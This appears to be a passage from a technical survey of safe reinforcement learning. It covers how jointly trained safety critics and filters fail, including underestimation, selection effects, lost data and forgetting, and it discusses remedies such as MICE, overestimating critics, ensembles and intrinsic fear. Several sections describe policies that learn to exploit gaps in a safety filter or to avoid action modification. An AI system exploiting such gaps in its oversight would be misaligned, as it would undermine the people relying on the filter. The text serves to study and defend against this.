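With invented numbers, the A-and-B example can illustrate how joint training makes a small error matter. The critic predicts failure under the task policy and filter together, and the risk threshold is 0.3. The task policy proposes rushing at B because it earns more reward. The true risk of rushing is always 0.45, but the critic's estimate drifts downwards.

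| Estimated risk of rushing at B | What the agent does at B | Estimated risk of advancing from A | True risk of advancing from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Creeps, because the filter refuses the rush | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | Creeps, because the filter refuses the rush | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | Rushes | 0.261 | 0.405 |
| 0.25 | Rushes | 0.225 | 0.405 |

When the estimate reaches 0.25, both the rush and the advance pass the filter, although the true risk of each is above the threshold. The check at A cannot catch the error at B because the critic computes the risk at A by multiplying its estimate at B by 0.9, so the advance passes whenever the rush does.

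Between the second and third rows, the estimate for rushing falls by only 0.02, but the true risk of advancing jumps from 0 to 0.405 because the agent now behaves differently at B. If the critic were predicting the future of one fixed policy, an error of 0.02 at B could shift the estimate at A by at most 0.018. In joint training, a very small update can change the correct values a lot, so the movement $d$ in the error formula need not be small.

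An estimate can drift like this while the filter blocks every rush at B. The critic receives no new records of rushing there, but training on other states still changes the network that produces the estimate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a related gap in a critic that learns only from a safety policy's own actions. If that policy never drags a bag along a table, the critic has hardly any data for rating dragging when a task policy later proposes it.

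New failures can correct the error. Suppose each new record moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. A failed rush has a target of 0.9, so it raises an estimate of 0.25 to 0.315, and the filter blocks rushes again. By then the agent has failed at least once, and the task policy may have earned reward from rushes that went well. While rushes are blocked, the critic receives no new records of them, so its estimate can start to drift again.

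### The policy and the filter as players in a game

Since each component's best behaviour depends on the other's, some researchers describe the pair as a game. In Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *DESTA*, the players are a Task Agent and a Safety Agent. At each step, the Task Agent moves first by proposing an action. The Safety Agent moves second, with the proposal in view, and either lets it through or substitutes its own action. If $a_t$ is the action that the system executes, the Task Agent maximises

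$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the Safety Agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-\ell(s_t,a_t)-\kappa\, i_t\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly an action violates the constraints, $i_t$ is 1 when the Safety Agent takes over and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is a fixed penalty for each takeover, which discourages the Safety Agent from taking over when doing so would improve safety only slightly. The two agents' objectives differ but are not opposed, since a violation does not in itself increase the Task Agent's reward.

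A game is at a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it can be dangerous. Suppose the Safety Agent receives a penalty of 1 for a failure, so that letting a rush at B go ahead has an expected penalty of 0.45. With $\kappa=0.1$, the game has an equilibrium in which the Safety Agent takes over and the agent creeps. With $\kappa=0.5$, a takeover would add more penalty than it removes, so the game has an equilibrium in which the agent rushes and fails half the time.

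Even the safe equilibrium does not determine which actions the Task Agent proposes. If the Safety Agent always replaces a fast movement with a slow one, the Task Agent has no reason to stop proposing the fast one, because both proposals lead to the same executed action (action aliasing).

Mguni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed task policy, repeated updates converge to the Safety Agent's optimal values. This result covers their use of the method to make an existing policy safer, but not the case where both policies keep changing. Another of their theorems concerns the full algorithm with linear approximations, but it assumes that the states visited follow a stationary process, which generally isn't true while the policies are still learning.

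In theory, the Safety Agent can decide when to take over by comparing the value of taking over with the value of allowing the proposed action. In practice, training was unstable when the researchers learned these values and the takeover rule at the same time, so they trained a third policy that only decides whether to take over.

With this change, joint training worked in small tasks. In a route-finding task, reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, each step subtracted 5, and each point in an unsafe zone had a 50% chance of a safety cost of 100. The two agents learned together and found the shortest safe route, with a total reward of 70, while the six competing methods went through the unsafe zone. In a simulated lunar landing, the two agents had the lowest safety costs during and after training. These experiments show that joint training can succeed without a proof of convergence, but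 the policy has few errors to find in a task with only a few routes.

The order in which the players move within a step is separate from how fast each one learns. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a policy and the learned environment model it trains on as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower makes the best response. To approximate this in training, the follower learns quickly and the leader slowly. By analogy, a fast-learning filter would have time to become accurate for each version of the policy, while a fast-learning policy would have time to adapt to each version of the filter, including its errors.

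Other researchers replace the task policy with an adversary that tries to make the safety controller fail. *MAGICS* (2024) describes an algorithm for this kind of training, and the resulting filter does not depend on what one task policy proposes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this algorithm to train filters for four-legged robots that compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

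In one study, researchers froze the filters before the task policies learned to play against each other. Each policy still faced a changing opponent, but the rules for when the filters intervene stayed fixed. In simulated matches with identical roles, the study's robots had a higher win rate than those using eight competing methods.

Wu and colleagues also extend the separation theorem to such games. If both filters are perfect, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when players are limited to safe policies. The safety comes from the filters, which are assumed to be perfect. The equilibrium adds only that neither robot could score better by switching to another safe policy, and this isn't guaranteed against an opponent that uses unsafe policies.

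### Adaptation without an intention to evade

Reward maximisation alone can lead a policy to favour dangerous actions that a filter wrongly allows. If these actions bring more reward than the alternatives, training makes them more likely, as it would any other rewarding action. The policy may look as if it is trying to get round the filter, but it needs no representation of the filter to behave this way.

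Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this formally. They add to the Markov decision process a rule that can change the agent's action before it takes effect, and compare how different learning methods respond to it. A method that keeps whichever policy earns the most total reward will find the best policy with the rule in place. That policy may steer towards states where the rule interferes less, or choose actions that do not trigger it. Langlois and Everitt call these tendencies adversarial incentives, but define them by cause and effect in the learning problem, not by anything the agent wants.

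Q-learning, by contrast, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent can always choose the best one next. In their analysis, it learns the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions. This policy has no incentive to avoid the rule, because its training ignores the rule.

Whether Q-learning accounts for the filter depends on which action the program records. If it records the executed action, as for DESTA's Task Agent, Q-learning ignores the filter. If it records the action the policy proposed, even when the filter replaced it, as in *Recovery RL*, the filter becomes part of the environment and Q-learning adapts to it.

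Neither kind of training protects the agent in the A-and-B example. A policy that ignores the filter proposes rushing at B throughout training, and the filter lets it through as soon as the estimate falls below the threshold. A policy that adapts to the filter learns no preference between rushing and creeping while the filter treats them alike, but if it tries rushing once the filter allows it, it learns that rushing brings more reward. An observer who saw only the executed actions could mistake either policy for one that had deliberately found a gap in the filter.

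Langlois and Everitt's rule stays fixed, so their analysis covers only how the policy adapts. A jointly trained filter changes too, and the actions the policy newly proposes then determine which of the filter's errors the agent acts on.

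## How the policy comes to favour actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe

A safety critic can be right on average and still allow far more danger than its average error suggests, because its estimates determine which actions the agent executes. The agent executes actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold or, in some designs, the action with the lowest estimate. The task policy then learns to repeat the ones that bring reward. Each of these steps favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

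### Choosing the lowest of several estimates

Suppose the gripper is beside the carton and the task policy suggests ten movements, each with a true risk of 0.35. The risk threshold is 0.3, so a perfect critic would refuse them all. The real critic makes independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05. A movement passes if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is

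$$1-0.841^{10}\approx 0.82 .$$

If the agent takes the movement with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate averages 0.27, although the true risk is 0.35. With 100 candidates, at least one almost always passes, and the lowest estimate averages about 0.22. Drawing more candidates here only makes the agent more likely to find a movement whose risk the critic underestimates.

Choosing the lowest estimate is still a sensible rule when the candidates differ in true risk. If one of the ten has a true risk of 0.25, it gets the lowest estimate about two-thirds of the time. The rule does the most harm in states where none of the candidates is safe.

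A real network's errors are not independent, because similar actions in the same state tend to get similar errors. If all ten errors were identical, the chance that at least one action passes would fall back to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would be about 54%. But the errors also persist. If the critic underestimates an action's risk once, it will do so again the next time the agent visits that state, unless training happens to change the estimate, and similar actions will probably pass too.

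Selection can also distort the critic's training. A critic for the safest policy computes its targets from the lowest estimate at the next step, which on average is too low, and each target builds on the one before. If selection lowers the estimate by 0.01 at every step, the shortfall can grow to $0.01\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ over a long path, which is 0.04 with $\gamma=0.8$ and 0.99 with $\gamma=0.99$. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this build-up and reports that SAC-Lag, a version of soft actor-critic with an adjustable penalty on cost, severely underestimated costs and kept to its constraints poorly.

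### How reward picks out the critic's errors

The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) discards every action whose predicted risk is above the threshold and takes the most valuable of the rest. If dangerous actions tend to earn more reward, a dangerous action wrongly rated below the threshold will often be the one it takes.

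Training has the same effect more slowly. Suppose a fast movement has a true risk of 0.35 everywhere, and the critic's errors are fixed, so that it wrongly rates the movement as safe in 16% of states. An untrained policy that proposes the movement one time in ten executes it at 1.6% of steps. If the movement earns enough extra reward to outweigh what the agent loses when a failure ends the attempt, the policy learns to propose it wherever the critic rates it as safe. The share of steps then rises tenfold, to 16%, with the same critic. It can rise further if the policy also learns to steer towards the states where the critic makes this error.

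*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why such errors matter more in a safety critic than in a reward critic. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so adding 0.1 to all its estimates does not change the ranking. A filter compares a safety critic's estimates with a fixed threshold, so if they are all 0.1 too low, a threshold of 0.3 admits every action with a true risk of up to 0.4.

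### Measured underestimation and a memory of danger

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured underestimation bias in two standard algorithms. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update to policies predicted to stay within a cost limit. PID Lagrangian uses a feedback controller to adjust a penalty on cost. Both use a cost critic to steer the policy, but neither has a filter.

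The researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared this average with the critic's estimate. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated costs in the environments tested. Outdated data cannot explain the underestimation, because both algorithms are on-policy. Gao and colleagues attribute it to selection, in which each update made while the agent exceeds its limit moves the policy towards actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates.

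Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited. It raises the cost of any state that resembles them by an amount proportional to

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},$$

where $\ell_i$ are the distances to the ten nearest states in memory and $\xi=0.001$. An identical state adds 1 to the sum, and a state at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated close to known dangers. Its weight rises when the critic's estimates fall below the costs measured in recent runs, and drops when they exceed them. The weight also shrinks as training goes on, so that the estimates can settle on the true cost.

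Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs each. In the running tasks, the average cost stayed within its limit throughout training. In the navigation tasks, MICE violated the cost limit less than the other methods did and earned similar or higher reward. The bias in its cost estimates approached zero.

Making the critic more pessimistic everywhere did not work as well. When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the reward fell, and the agent violated its limit more often with 5 than with 3. They also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, as *Recovery RL* does for risk. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and they attributed the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks.

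The memory can only help with dangers that resemble those the agent has already met. The proof that MICE converges also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which a safety filter is designed to prevent.

### A critic trained to overestimate

Instead of correcting the bias afterwards, Bharadhwaj and colleagues build an overestimate into the critic's loss. If $y$ is the usual training target, the loss is

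$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The first part pushes risk estimates up for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and down for actions in the stored data. If the critic could set each estimate separately, the loss would be lowest at

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right),$$

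where $\mu(a)$ is the action's share of the data in that state. With the paper's $\alpha=0.5$, an action that makes up half of the data and 60% of the policy's choices gets an extra 0.1. If the policy moves to 80% before the data catch up, the extra is 0.3. The estimate therefore rises whenever the policy shifts towards an action faster than evidence about it comes in, which directly counters the selection effect.

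The same formula lowers the estimates of actions that the policy has moved away from. If the alternative action makes up half of the data but only 40% of the policy's choices, its estimate drops by 0.1. The estimates are too high on average over the policy's choices, by 0.02 in this case, but an individual action can still look safer than it is.

Taking the lowest of up to 100 estimates then brings back some of the selection effect. In the earlier example with ten movements, adding 0.1 to every estimate would cut the chance that at least one passes from 82% to about 1%. With 100 movements, the chance would still be about 13%.

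The threshold in this method is also very strict. With a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 0.03 failures per episode, it cannot exceed 0.0003, and it is zero in the first round of training. A neural network's errors are probably much larger than that, so the agent may often find that none of its 100 candidates is acceptable and fall back on the one with the lowest estimate.

The method nevertheless did well in five simulated tasks, with four training runs each. Two involved navigating around traps, two had a robot arm push a block without toplling it or pushing it out of bounds, and one had a four-legged robot walk without falling. The method earned similar or higher reward than earlier safe-exploration methods, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that it had 50% fewer failures in the best case. One competitor, which used 20 networks as in *Leave no Trace*, eventually failed almost as rarely,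 but the new method reached a low failure rate much earlier in training.

It is unclear how much of the safety comes from the overestimate. Performance was nearly the same with $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although the formula above implies a hundredfold difference in the overestimate between the smallest and largest. Much of the safety may have come from choosing among 100 candidates and limiting the size of policy updates.

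### Testing the failure bound

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\epsilon_C\,\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the chosen limit, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of the new policy's actions. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest true change in risk in any single state when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses the action.

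With the paper's settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the third term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. The bound is informative only if it is below 1, since a probability can't exceed 1. Without an overestimate, and with a limit of 0.05, this requires $\epsilon_C$ to be below 0.0007.

The overestimate seems to offer a way out, because the bound subtracts $100\,\Delta$. But the theorem also requires the new policy to satisfy the limit according to the critic's inflated estimates. No policy can do that if the estimates are inflated too much, and it follows that $\Delta$ is at most $0.01\,\chi+\epsilon_C$. Putting this value into the bound leaves at least

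$$\chi-(\chi+100\,\epsilon_C)+1{,}400\,\epsilon_C=1{,}300\,\epsilon_C .$$

The bound is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0008, however pessimistic the critic is. It guarantees a failure rate of at most 5% only if $\epsilon_C$ is below 0.00004. In the A-and-B example, suppose the old policy always creeps at B and the new one rushes 1% of the time. With $\gamma=0.99$, this raises the risk at B by about 0.005, and the bound is already above 6.

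The researchers' own argument for the guarantee has the same difficulty. They cannot know $\epsilon_C$ before an update, so they assume its largest possible value, 2. The overestimate $\Delta$ would then have to exceed 28, even though they cap the critic's estimates at 1. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is inaccurate, and say that it held for most of training in their experiments. The observed failure rates fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. This is evidence that the method works in those tasks, but the theorem does not explain why.

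Gao and colleagues' bound for MICE contains the same term with the same settings. They limit total cost to 25 rather than limiting a probability, and the term alone exceeds 25 once $\epsilon_C$ reaches 0.018.

### Asking several critics

A filter can also use the highest estimate from several critics trained from different random starts. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with four cost critics, so that one low estimate is not enough to let an action through, and describes the rule as a heuristic. The table applies the rule to the example with a threshold of 0.3, assuming the critics' errors are independent. The last column is for an action with a true risk of 0.25, which the filter should allow.

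| Number of critics | One dangerous action passes | At least one of ten passes | Filter blocks a safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 23% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 50% |

Guo and colleagues instead average the estimates of several cost critics and add a multiple of their standard deviation. If five critics estimate 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, the average is 0.25 and the filter would allow the action. Adding one standard deviation raises the estimate to about 0.305, so the filter would reject it. When the critics agree, the correction is small and the filter still allows safe actions.

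Real ensembles gain less than the table suggests because their critics usually all train on the same data. If the stored runs include no case of the gripper pulling a half-empty carton, every critic may make the same mistake by extrapolating from full cartons, and their agreement would then wrongly suggest that the estimate is reliable.

### Refusing when the evidence is thin

SEVI, by Shithil and Liu, also intervenes when its critic has too little relevant data. For each action, the network outputs an expected noise level $v$ and an amount of evidence $\nu$, and the uncertainty is $v/\nu$. In the USB task, the recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. For example, an action with an estimated risk of 0.2 and $v=2$ would pass if $\nu=10$, which gives an uncertainty of 0.2, but not if $\nu=2$, which gives an uncertainty of 1.

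The loss penalises the network for outputting high evidence when its prediction is wrong. To check whether the uncertainty depends on the amount of data, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failed runs from one spot where the connector gets stuck. On 50 new runs from the same spot, the uncertainty fell steadily as the training data grew.

In the real USB task, the uncertainty check appears to account for nearly all of SEVI's advantage over the baseline critic, which estimates only risk. The finished policies succeeded in 83% of attempts with SEVI, 66% with SEVI without the check, and 68% with the baseline. Training produced 15, 32 and 35 unsafe events respectively. SEVI's advantage over the baseline was proportionally smaller in the simulated tasks, with 154 unsafe events against 220 for pulling out a block and 310 against 358 for carrying a nut to a peg.

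SEVI's critic trains before the task begins, and its thresholds stay fixed afterwards. These results therefore show that an uncertainty check can help when the policy moves into areas where a critic that has finished training has little data, but they do not test a critic that changes along with the policy.

The check also misses many dangers. The table gives the share of unsafe runs each critic flagged and, after the slash, the share of safe runs it let pass. In the "changed" conditions, the researchers moved the nut and the peg, or changed the area around the USB port.

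| Critic | Nut, familiar | Nut, changed | USB, familiar | USB, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, risk only | 23% / 81% | 38% / 59% | 58% / 81% | 51% / 65% |
| Ensemble of five | 39% / 89% | 34% / 85% | 82% / 75% | 43% / 85% |
| SEVI, risk only | 27% / 77% | 38% / 54% | 52% / 80% | 54% / 64% |
| SEVI | 66% / 83% | 48% / 83% | 82% / 86% | 57% / 91% |

In the changed nut task, SEVI still missed more than half of the unsafe runs. Its uncertainty check raised the share of unsafe runs flagged by 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in familiar conditions. One likely reason is that a trained network estimates the uncertainty, and its estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

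Another problem with comparing the two versions of SEVI is that they must have differed in more than the uncertainty check, perhaps also in their risk thresholds or training. An extra reason to intervene can only make a filter flag more runs, but the share of safe USB runs that passed in changed conditions rose from 64% to 91% with the check.

### The price of caution

Adding a fixed amount to every risk estimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If the critic in the ten-movement example added 0.1 to all its estimates, it would block an action with a true risk of 0.25 about 84% of the time instead of 16%. The filter would let through fewer dangerous movements, but it would also block most of the movements the robot could safely have learned from.

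Some designers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares its critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On flat ground with external pushes, both were right in about 62% of episodes. The new critic raised more false alarms, which the paper justifies by arguing that a missed danger is worse in high-risk settings. Critics with equal accuracy can make very different kinds of errors, so a designer has to know the rates of both false alarms and missed dangers.

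Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that if their critic greatly overestimates risk, the agent may never find an acceptable action and the program would keep drawing candidates forever, so they stop after 100. Even with moderate caution, the reward rose more slowly when they set a stricter limit on failures.

Extreme pessimism does not guarantee safety either. Guo and colleagues compared their method with CPQ, which deliberately overestimates costs, on four running tasks where agents learned only from stored data. In the task with the HalfCheetah robot, CPQ exceeded the cost limit almost fifteenfold. In the two-legged walking task, both methods stayed within the limit, but CPQ scored 0.08 and their method scored 0.74, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data.

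Caution hinders the agent less when it applies only where the critic's estimates are doubtful. MICE raises costs near known dangers, and SEVI intervenes where data are scarce. Both reduced violations without lowering performance in the reported tests. But an agent that is still exploring has little data about most actions, so an uncertainty check will also block many safe ones. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) identifies the lack of a principled way to combine cautious cost estimates with exploration as a key gap in off-policy methods. When the check blocks a safe action, the robot collects no data that could correct the false alarm.

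## How vetoes and safe behaviour deprive the critic of data

A safety critic needs records of both safe and dangerous actions, and joint training can deprive it of both. If the filter blocks a safe action, the robot never carries it out, so the critic gets no record that it was safe. Once the task policy has learned to behave safely, the robot rarely fails, and newer records gradually replace the old failures in the replay buffer.

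### False alarms that nothing corrects

Suppose one way of gripping the carton fails 10% of the time, well below the risk threshold of 0.3. For simplicity, assume the filter estimates the grip's risk as the share of attempts so far that failed. If the first failure comes on the first, second or third attempt, the estimate is 1, 0.5 or 0.33 respectively. All three exceed the threshold, so the filter blocks the grip. The chance of at least one failure in three attempts, and therefore of a block, is $1-0.9^3$, about 27%.

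More attempts would bring the estimate back down, but the robot makes none. With 100 such grips, it would permanently lose about 27. Random errors tend to shrink the permitted region because an estimate that is too high and leads to a block is never corrected, while the robot still executes actions whose estimates are too low and eventually corrects them after a failure. A neural network can soften this effect, since success with one grip may lower the estimate for a similar one that the filter blocks. But a failure with one grip can also raise the estimates for similar safe grips enough to block them.

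Learning theorists study a simple version of this problem called apple tasting. A learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Helmbold and colleagues (2000), who showed how a learner can cope by choosing partly at random.

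Suppose a learner that always saw the answer would discard at most $M$ good apples out of $T$. If the learner now tastes each apple it would have discarded with probability $p$, it needs about $M/p$ wrong discards to collect the same $M$ corrections. It also tastes at most about $pT$ extra rotten apples. The total is lowest at $p=\sqrt{M/T}$:

$$\frac{M}{p}+pT=2\sqrt{MT}.$$

With $M=4$ and $T=10{,}000$, the learner tastes a fraction $p$ = 2% of the apples it would have discarded and makes up to 400 mistakes instead of 4. Half of these mistakes are tastings of rotten apples, which for a robot would be failures. If a failure is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best $p$ falls to 0.2%, which gives up to 20 failures and about 2,000 false alarms.

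The number of mistakes also depends on what the learner knows in advance. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, exactly one kind of apple is rotten. A learner that tastes every apple until it finds a rotten one, and then discards only that kind, makes at most one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, the number of mistakes can grow with the square root of $T$. By analogy, false alarms are hardest to correct where most actions are dangerous.

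A robot's decisions also affect which states it reaches, which the apple model leaves out. If the filter wrongly blocks the advance from A to B in the earlier example, the critic gets no records of what happens at B.

### How far a permitted region can grow

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) investigate how far an agent can extend its permitted region without ever failing. The agent starts with a rough model that lists every next state that might follow each state and action. It may take an action only if it could stay safe from every next state listed. It tries the permitted actions, removes next states that the results rule out, and recalculates the region. Shortening the lists can make more actions permissible but never fewer, so the region never shrinks.

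The researchers prove that the region cannot grow unless new data shorten the list for some action outside the region. All the data come from inside, so to learn about actions outside, the agent has to assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose a 1-centimetre push tilts the carton by 2 degrees, each extra centimetre adds at most 3 degrees, and the robot can recover from any tilt up to 15 degrees. Every push up to 5.3 centimetres is then safe. If a 5-centimetre push tilts the carton by only 8 degrees, the limit rises to 7.3 centimetres.

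This process can stop before the agent has found every safe action. For example, it will probably miss a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous one. In classic control tasks, the algorithm expanded the permitted region without a violation, but it assumes an environment without randomness and a starting model that never excludes the true result. A learned safety critic has no such model, and its permitted region can shrink as well as grow.

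Some learned shields avoid the problem by restricting unfamiliar actions less during training than afterwards. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) proposes a final shield that treats every transition missing from its learned model as a violation. This shield would prohibit exploration during training, so the agent trains with a more permissive one.

The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also learns during training and blocks actions known to cause undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, it reduced training episodes with such behaviour by about 77% compared with an unshielded agent. A permissive shield lets the agent keep collecting new data, but it cannot stop a mistake unlike any the agent has made before.

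False alarms can also keep an agent from completing its task. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a planner had up to 60 actions to reach a goal without touching anything, and the filters evaluated its actions from compressed descriptions of images. Filters that used the planner's description blocked so many safe actions that the planner missed most goals. A filter with a separate description learned for safety prevented most contacts, and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. All the filters learned from logged data, so the experiment shows how false alarms affect the planner's success but not whether joint training causes them.

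### How dangers drop out of the replay buffer

Suppose a replay buffer holds the latest million transitions, 2% of them failures. The task policy then improves until only 0.01% of its steps end in failure. The table shows how the number of failures in the buffer falls as new transitions replace old ones, and how many failures the critic's average training batch of 256 contains.

| New transitions since the improvement | Failures in the buffer | Failures per batch |
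|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 5.1 |
| 500,000 | 10,050 | 2.6 |
| 900,000 | 2,090 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.03 |

By the end, only about one batch in 40 contains a failure. Some kinds of failure may have disappeared. If the robot used to both crush and drop cartons, and now occasionally drops one but never crushes any, all 100 remaining failures are drops.

A critic that stored a separate number for each state and action would keep its old estimates. In a neural network, however, training on safe states can make the estimates for dangerous actions drift, as with rushing at B in the earlier example. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can lead to a cycle in which the agent fails, becomes safe again, and the critic forgets again.

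### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this cycle in agents that had no filter. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that learn the value of each action from a replay buffer. Once the buffer no longer contains any catastrophes, nothing in the training data discourages the agent from causing another.

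Adventure Seeker is a simple game built to demonstrate the problem. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest near the right edge. A player who goes over either edge falls, and the game ends. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off.

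The remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network alongside the DQN to predict whether a state will soon lead to catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. Every training batch for the fear network takes half its examples from each, so dangers never become rare in its training. If $y$ is the DQN's usual training target, the new target is

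$$y-\lambda F(s'),$$

where $F(s')$ is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the next state and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The fear network resembles a safety critic, but it only changes what the agent learns and never blocks an action.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the danger buffer at first covered only a few steps before each catastrophe, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear network gave a warning five steps ahead, too late to save the pole. The buffer was therefore extended to 20 steps, and the agents then did far better than the plain DQN.

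Intrinsic fear increased the reward in all three Atari games tested. It also reduced the number of lives lost in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* the agent lost lives about as often as the plain DQN. The researchers suggest that the agent may have accepted these losses in exchange for a higher score.

A DQN trained more often on catastrophic states, but without a fear network, did no better than the plain DQN. This suggests that training on old failures may not be enough if the agent gets no warning in the states leading up to them. The experiments show that the whole method can stop repeated failures, but they did not track whether the fear network's predictions stayed accurate.

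The penalty can also lower the average reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that the drop is at most $\lambda\epsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.005 for the Atari setting of $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.4 for the Adventure Seeker setting of $\lambda=40$.

### Later evidence of forgetting

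*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured forgetting more directly. A person watched an agent play the Atari game *Pong* for about four hours and blocked it whenever it was about to move its paddle into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. A classifier, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt.

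Even after mastering the game, the agent occasionally tried to enter the zone. To find out why, the researchers switched off its learning, its random choice of actions, or both. The table gives the average number of attempts per game.

| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the policy's most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

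Removing the randomness alone did not stop the attempts, while switching off learning sharply reduced them. The probability the policy assigned to a forbidden move also varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. These results are strong evidence that continued learning made the policy forget, but they are not evidence of forgetting in the Blocker, whose training had finished.

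Examples of danger also became much rarer as the agent improved. At first, about one observation in 166 was an attempt to enter the zone, but later only about one in 100,000 was. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the person took about four hours to collect 120 examples. With the later agent, it would have taken about 110 days.

*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) tested forgetting in a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. The researchers introduced an object into the environment and removed it a million steps later. When they emptied the replay buffer at that point, the model's prediction error rose dramatically. A model with a large buffer of old experience forgot far less.

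These experiments make it plausible that a safety critic forgets, but they measure forgetting only in policies and world models. A direct test would set aside some early failures and check at intervals how many the critic still flags.

### Keeping old failures

The obvious remedy is to keep old failures in the training data. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends storing safe and unsafe records in separate buffers and oversampling the unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* also uses separate buffers and draws a fixed share of each batch from each. FAITH uses one large buffer that keeps old unsafe transitions and those near the boundary of the safe set.

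These choices rest mainly on reasoning rather than experiments. The tests in the receding-horizon paper vary how far ahead the critic looks but not how it stores failures, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare FAITH with a version that discards old failures. The closest experiment is in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), where an agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The researchers sometimes restarted it from the starting states of episodes that had ended badly. The agent moved more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

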